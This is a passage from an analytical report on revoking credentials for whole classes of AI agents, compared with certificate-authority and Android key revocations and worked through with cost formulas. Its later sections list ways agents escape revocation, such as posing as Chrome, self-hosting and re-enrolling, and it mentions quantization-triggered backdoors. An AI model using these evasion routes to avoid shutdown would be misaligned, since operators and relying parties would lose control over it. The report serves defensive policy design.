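| Xenon 1 | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |

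The middle option is probably best for most dangerous faults, with an exemption for copies that Xenon has tested and repaired. The insurer could regain access by fine-tuning the repaired model in the same way. A ban on the family would make sense only if Xenon were untrustworthy or all its models had the fault. Sharif's design makes such a ban easy, since it gives each family one signing key.

Sometimes only a copy of a model has the fault. Sharif cites research in which attackers prepared models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved once quantized, with a success rate of 88.7%. In that case, relying parties should refuse the quantized copy and keep accepting the original.

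Records of descent depend on cooperation, because anyone can quantize a model with public weights without publishing a record. The *API-TAIL* test almost never flagged heavily quantized copies when the answers were short. Relying parties would therefore have to refuse all copies without records, including those made by hobbyists who had done nothing wrong.

### Privacy and class size

Android's batch keys show the conflict between privacy and precise revocation. Suppose a manufacturer has sold ten million phones and keys leak from ten of them:

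| Phones sharing each key | What an app learns from the key | Phones disabled by revoking the leaked keys |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | The phone is one of 100,000 | Up to 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | The phone is one of 1,000 | Up to 10,000 |
| 1 | Which phone it is | 10 |

Remotely issued keys avoid much of this conflict. Each key belongs to one phone, so revoking it harms nobody else, yet two apps can't compare keys to learn that they share a customer. Owners have to trust Google with their privacy instead. According to Bires, the server that checks a phone's permanent key never sees its attestation keys, so Google can't link them. That protects privacy but presumably makes it harder to deny new keys to a phone whose attestation key has leaked, because Google would first have to identify the phone.

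Each fact in an agent's certificate shrinks the class of agents that match it. If a million agents divide evenly among ten model versions, five platforms and 200 operators, naming the model version narrows an agent to one of 100,000. Adding the platform narrows it to one of 20,000, and adding the operator to one of 100. If only one company uses a fine-tuned model, the model's hash alone can identify that company. A bank may need to know which company it is dealing with, but a person whose agent reads the news has good reason not to give every website the same details.

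Zhou suggests a type of signature that lets an agent prove selected facts from its certificate and hide the rest. In principle, an agent could prove that its model was on an approved list without revealing which model it was. The full privacy-protecting version of Zhou's system takes 13.8 milliseconds to check, compared with 0.097 milliseconds for the basic version, but is still fast enough for most purposes. Relying parties would also need a way to recognize a revoked certificate without seeing its serial number.

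A relying party that already knows its customer can give up anonymity so that revocation shuts out fewer unaffected agents. GrapheneOS, which makes a privacy-focused version of Android, recommends that apps pair with a particular phone and remember its own key, so that keys leaked elsewhere can't be used to impersonate it. A bank could do the same with a customer's agent and keep accepting it after a leak forced the issuer to revoke a shared key. The bank would still need current evidence of which model the agent was running, because the remembered key would stay the same if the operator changed the model.

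## Comparing the cases: how large should a revocable class be?

One leaked Android key can disable 100,000 phones. The classes in the other cases ranged from one company's internal apps to every user of an AI model. In this table, the "switch" is whatever disabled the class, intentionally or not.

| Case | Who held the switch | What the class shared | Speed | Collateral shutdown | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
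| Perplexity, 2025 | Cloudflare | One platform's declared crawlers | Not published | Honest requests for users | Not published |
| Drift, 2025 | Salesforce and Salesloft | One app | Immediate, 12 days after the first known misuse | Every customer using the Salesforce connection | Still disabled in June 2026 |
| Gainsight, 2025 | Salesforce | One publisher | Immediate | Perhaps four in five customers | 20 days for the main product |
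| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US government, through Anthropic | One underlying model | Under 5 hours | Every legitimate user | 19 days for Fable 5 |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Browser makers | One authority | Days | 58,000 certificates to replace | Another authority |
| CNNIC, 2015 | Google | One authority | 12 days to the announcement | Little at first, as listed certificates still worked | Reapply |
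| Symantec, 2017–2018 | Browser makers | One authority's old system | 13 months, in two stages | Sites that missed the deadlines | A new certificate |
| Entrust, 2024 | Browser makers | One authority's later certificates | 137 days' notice in Chrome | No certificate in use on the cut-off date | Another authority |
| Let's Encrypt, 2020 | Let's Encrypt | One software bug | 56% in 5 days, the rest within 85 more | A few hundred sites at most | A new certificate |
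| DigiCert, 2024 | DigiCert | One faulty test | 5 days | 83,267 certificates to replace | A new certificate |
| Facebook, 2019 | Apple | One company's internal apps | Same day | All but one app | Under 2 days |
| GlobalSign, 2016 | Nobody (server error) | Certain intermediates | Next status check | Everyone affected | Up to 4 days |
| Firefox, 2019 | Nobody (expiry) | One intermediate | Up to 24 hours | Nearly all add-ons | Within a day for most |
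| Chromecast, 2025 | Nobody (expiry) | Two device models | Next connection | Everyone affected | 5 to 11 days |
| Android batch keys | Google | One factory key | Usually several days after a leak | Up to 99,999 phones per key | None for the owner |
| Intel SGX, 2018 | Each relying party | Outdated microcode | Not published | Machines that nobody had attacked | Install the update |

The size of the revoked class explains little of the collateral shutdown. Entrust had far more customers than Facebook had internal apps, but Apple's revocation stopped every one of those apps and Chrome's cut-off interrupted no working site. Google could give Entrust's customers time to find another authority before the cut-off because it knew of no attacker using Entrust's certificates.

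Shutdowns took hours rather than days when one organization controlled both the shutdown mechanism and the software or servers that responded to it, as Apple, Salesforce and Anthropic did. Recovery depended more on who could make the repair. Owners of SGX machines could do it themselves, unlike owners of phones with revoked factory keys.

### A threshold for revoking a class

Suppose an issuer knows that some agents in a class are harmful but does not know which ones. It can revoke the whole class, or leave it running while investigators find the harmful agents individually. The choice depends on five quantities:

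- p is the share of agents that are harmful.
- h is the harm that one harmful agent does per hour.
- T is the number of hours investigators need to find it.
- b is what one harmless agent loses per hour of outage.
- D is the length of the outage in hours.

Leaving the class running costs p × h × T per agent on average. Revoking it costs (1 − p) × b × D. Revoking is therefore better when:

p > bD / (bD + hT)

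With the invented values b = 1, D = 24, h = 50 and T = 72, the threshold is 24 / (24 + 3,600), or about 0.66%. In a class of 100,000 agents, revoking is better if at least 663 are harmful. A real issuer would have to estimate its own values.

The number of agents cancels out because doubling the class doubles both losses. It did not cancel out in the earlier calculation, which held total harm constant. Harm done before the decision also drops out, since revocation cannot undo it.

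The length of the outage changes the answer a great deal:

| Outage | Example | Revoke if the harmful share exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | A standby issuer is ready | 0.06% |
| 24 hours | The illustration above | 0.66% |
| 72 hours | Investigators must check every agent first | 1.96% |
| 240 hours | Salesloft's suspension | 6.25% |
| 456 hours | Fable 5's withdrawal | 11.24% |

The case in the third row is probably common. An issuer can end the outage before the search finishes only if it has a repair that works for the whole class, such as a corrected model or new keys. Without one, it must clear the agents one by one, and the harmless ones wait as long as the search takes.

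Faster investigation has the opposite effect. If good records let investigators find each harmful agent in one hour, revoking the class for a day is better only when at least about a third of its agents are harmful.

The issuer will rarely know p in the first few hours, but it can use p's expected value. If there is a one-in-ten chance that 20% of the agents are harmful, and otherwise none are, the expected value is 2%. That is above the 0.66% threshold, so the issuer should revoke, even though nine times out of ten it will have stopped every agent when none were harmful.

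The formula also ignores the useful work that faulty agents do. If every agent has the fault, p is 100% and revoking always looks better, however trivial the fault. On July 30, 2026, Salesforce turned off its Agentforce Web Agents because people could not click the links in their replies. It fixed the problem about two hours later by undoing a recent change. In a case like that, the issuer should ask whether an agent with broken links is worse than no agent.

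### Agents that are dangerous to stop

Suppose 1,000 agents in the class of 100,000 are harmful. Leaving the class running causes a loss of 1,000 × 50 × 72 = 3.6 million, and revoking it causes a loss of 99,000 × 24 = 2.4 million, so the issuer should revoke it.

Now suppose that ten of the harmless agents help run hospitals or a power grid, and that stopping one costs 10,000 an hour because it endangers people. Those ten add 2.4 million to the cost of revoking, bringing it to about 4.8 million. This doubles the threshold to about 1.3%, so the issuer should now leave the class running, although only one agent in every 10,000 does this critical work.

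If the issuer can exempt those ten, the cost of revoking the others falls back to 2.4 million and revocation is again the better choice. GlobalSign could not make such an exemption in 2020, when one electricity company delayed the revocation of two intermediate certificates.

Many people would refuse to assign a numerical value to a patient's life. They could instead forbid the issuer to stop any agent a patient's life depends on before a person has taken over its work, and apply the formula to the rest of the class.

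### When splitting a class helps

Suppose 500 of the 100,000 agents are harmful. That is 0.5% of the class, too few to justify revoking it for a day. Dividing the agents equally among ten issuers may change this. If all 500 are under one issuer, they make up 5% of its agents, and revoking that issuer leaves the other 90,000 agents unaffected. If they are spread evenly, 0.5% of each issuer's agents are harmful, so revoking any one issuer is no easier to justify than revoking the whole class.

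Splitting a class therefore helps only if the split divides the agents the same way the fault does. In the next example, the 100,000 agents divide evenly among two models, five platforms and 200 operators, and every operator uses both models on all five platforms. The last three columns give the number of agents an issuer would have to stop to be sure of stopping all the harmful ones.

| Fault | Agents at fault | Classes by model | Classes by platform | Classes by operator |
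|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model version | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Stolen platform key | 20,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| One bad operator | 500 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 500 |

A flaw in a model appears wherever the model runs. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that when an organization starts many agents from one specification, they can all have the same flaw. Model classes could also be very large. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A separate issuer for each model version would at least spare users of versions without the flaw from the revocation.

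A thief with a platform's key can sign a certificate naming any model, so the relying party cannot trust the model field in any certificate from that platform. Giving the platform a separate key for each model would help only if a thief who stole one key could not also steal the others, and at DigiNotar the intruder controlled all eight signing servers.

A bad operator is the easiest of the three to isolate, provided that somebody has recorded which agents belong to it. One way around the ordering problem is to give each agent separate certificates for its model, platform and operator. Issuers could then choose which class to revoke once they know where the fault lies. In this example, they could stop 50,000, 20,000 or 500 agents.

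As a rough guide, a class should contain the agents that one fault or one stolen key can affect, and no others. Dividing it further gives issuers more keys to protect and more expiry dates to miss, and does nothing to contain the fault.

### Milder measures

An issuer could keep renewing existing agents' certificates but refuse to certify new agents. Like Entrust's cut-off date, this would not stop a thief who has the signing key or agents already running a flawed model.

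Relying parties could instead limit the class to safe actions, such as letting agents read an account but not make payments from it. Reid and colleagues suggest hard limits on how fast an agent acts, how many resources it uses and how often it calls tools, though they note that the right limits are difficult to choose. Suppose such limits cost a harmless agent a fifth of what a shutdown would, and prevent 90% of the harm. With the earlier numbers, the average loss per agent is:

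| Harmful share | Leave running | Limit | Revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 5.2 | 24.0 |
| 1% | 36.0 | 8.4 | 23.8 |
| 10% | 360.0 | 40.3 | 21.6 |

Limits are the cheapest choice when the harmful share is between about 0.15% and 5%, a range that includes many of the cases in which an issuer would otherwise hesitate. But payment limits would not have stopped the Drift intruder, who only needed to read and export records.

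A staged cut-off stops the class in groups. If an issuer stops four equal groups six hours apart, the average agent runs nine hours longer than under immediate revocation. The delay may let the issuer discover, after stopping only the first 25,000 agents, that a hospital depends on the class. Restoration can be gradual too. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back first. A staged cut-off is a poor defence against a fast attack, because nine hours is long enough to copy a database and agents in the later groups can keep spreading malicious instructions.

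Critical services could have their own exempt issuer, as Apple and Google did under Symantec's roots. This works when the main issuer has failed but the exempt one is sound, but not when the model is at fault, because a hospital's copy of Xenon 2 has the same flaw as a travel agency's. The issuer also needs to agree in advance which services are critical, which DigiCert had not done in 2024.

For the largest classes, the issuer could require several people to sign a revocation. Suppose each signer independently makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. If two of three signatures are enough, the group decides wrongly 2.8% of the time. Requiring all three would reduce mistaken revocations to 0.1% but block 27% of justified ones.

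As with the votes in AIGA, these figures do not hold if the signers all rely on the same false report. A signature rule also does not protect against a missed expiry date, and it can cause a dangerous delay if the emergency comes at night. One compromise is to let any one signer suspend the class for an hour and require a second signature to extend the suspension. A hacked signer could still cause an hour's outage, but the agents would return without repairs.

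### What escapes a hierarchy

These calculations assume that revocation stops every harmful agent. If a share e of them find a way to continue, the threshold becomes:

p > bD / (bD + (1 − e)hT)

In the original example, the threshold rises from 0.66% to 1.3% if half of the harmful agents escape revocation, and to 6.25% if 90% do. The outage for harmless agents is the same in either case, because honest operators do not try to evade revocation.

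The simplest way to escape revocation is to present no credential. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests, while six of the 30 agents identified themselves much as an ordinary Chrome browser does. Signing has probably spread since then, and specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* mentions a growing list of major crawlers that sign their requests.

Websites that refuse agents by name give them a reason to hide their identity. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited 4,705 popular sites in October 2026, using the same software under different names. When it claimed to be an AI crawler or agent, 18% to 28% of the sites refused it, depending on the name, compared with 0.5% when it claimed to be Firefox. On a subset of about 1,000 sites, 61% to 69% of the refusals disappeared when the software claimed to be Chrome.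 An agent that a site bans by name can therefore often get back in by claiming to be a browser.

Some agents do not need to pretend to be a person. Loosemore (2026) explains in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, that an agent may work inside its user's own browser or phone, so the website receives the same cookies, account details and device information as it would from the user.

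People can also run an openly available model privately, where revocation has no effect. If their agents do contact other services, there may still be no issuer to revoke, because, as Reid and colleagues note, commercial platforms can certify their own agents but nobody has a comparable role for self-hosted ones.

A revoked agent may also enroll again with another issuer. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. With about 88 agents per person, losing one identity would matter little. Issuers could tie each agent to a verified person or company and share a list of those they have banned. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses such links and warns that reducing anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers.

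Finally, an operator can put a new model behind the same agent. Nine of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* let users choose among models from different developers. This lets honest operators shorten an outage by switching away from a withdrawn model, but it also lets criminals switch models and keep the same instructions.

### Demanding credentials for high-stakes actions

A relying party can reduce these escapes by requiring credentials where mistakes would do serious harm. A bank might let unsigned software read its public interest rates but require a valid certificate before an agent transfers money. Revoking the agent's issuer would then stop the agent from making transfers at that bank, though it might still be able to act elsewhere.

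For a request with serious consequences, Loosemore recommends that the service verify the operator's signature, confirm that the person's permission covers this exact action, and apply its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the person. The first two checks work only if the service knows it is dealing with an agent. The third also protects against an agent that looks like a logged-in customer, so a bank would need it even if most agents carried certificates.

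A service can also give agents a separate entrance, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. In an emergency, the service could close that channel while people kept using the website. Few agents would use the channel unless it offered something better, such as faster access, and closing it would not stop agents that used the website instead.

There is some evidence that sites will treat verified agents differently. Chen and colleagues found 180 pages that sites blocked their software from fetching when it claimed to be Anthropic's page-fetching agent. They then had the real agent, which sends its requests from addresses that Anthropic publishes, try to fetch the same pages. It received 77% of them, and the sites blocked only 2%. The agent declined to fetch most of the rest.

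Cloudflare and Akamai could also enforce much of a ban. They handled traffic for 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Their reach is therefore closer to a browser maker's, though a published address still cannot single out one faulty model.

Adoption inside companies is at an early stage. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by Postman, which makes software for working with APIs. About four in ten had not worked out how agents' credentials should work, and three in ten let agents use the same credentials as any other program. About a third gave each agent its own identity. Only 9% had a process for retiring an agent, so many companies would probably struggle to switch off their own agents, let alone a whole class of agents belonging to others.

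Relying parties also need an issuer they can all trust. Reid and colleagues conclude that the technical standards for agent credentials are mature but that no widely trusted issuer exists. Their model for such an issuer is Let's Encrypt, which made certificates free and automatic for websites. They argue that no single organization has the authority or funding to do the same for agents.

They identify two further gaps. The first is that an issuer has no reliable way to announce a revocation without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check the credential. Short-lived credentials are the usual substitute, but they work poorly for long-running agents. The second gap is that nobody has set up a way to halt agents across several platforms at once, and it is unclear whether a company that triggered such a halt would have legal protection against claims from those it interrupted.

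Visa and Mastercard come closest to filling the role for shopping agents, because shops already depend on them and they can refuse the payment. Even there, Akamai, which sells tools for checking such agents, expects adoption to take time and investment from everyone involved. For agents in general, Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body could organize an issuer with government funding, but none had taken this on by August 2026.
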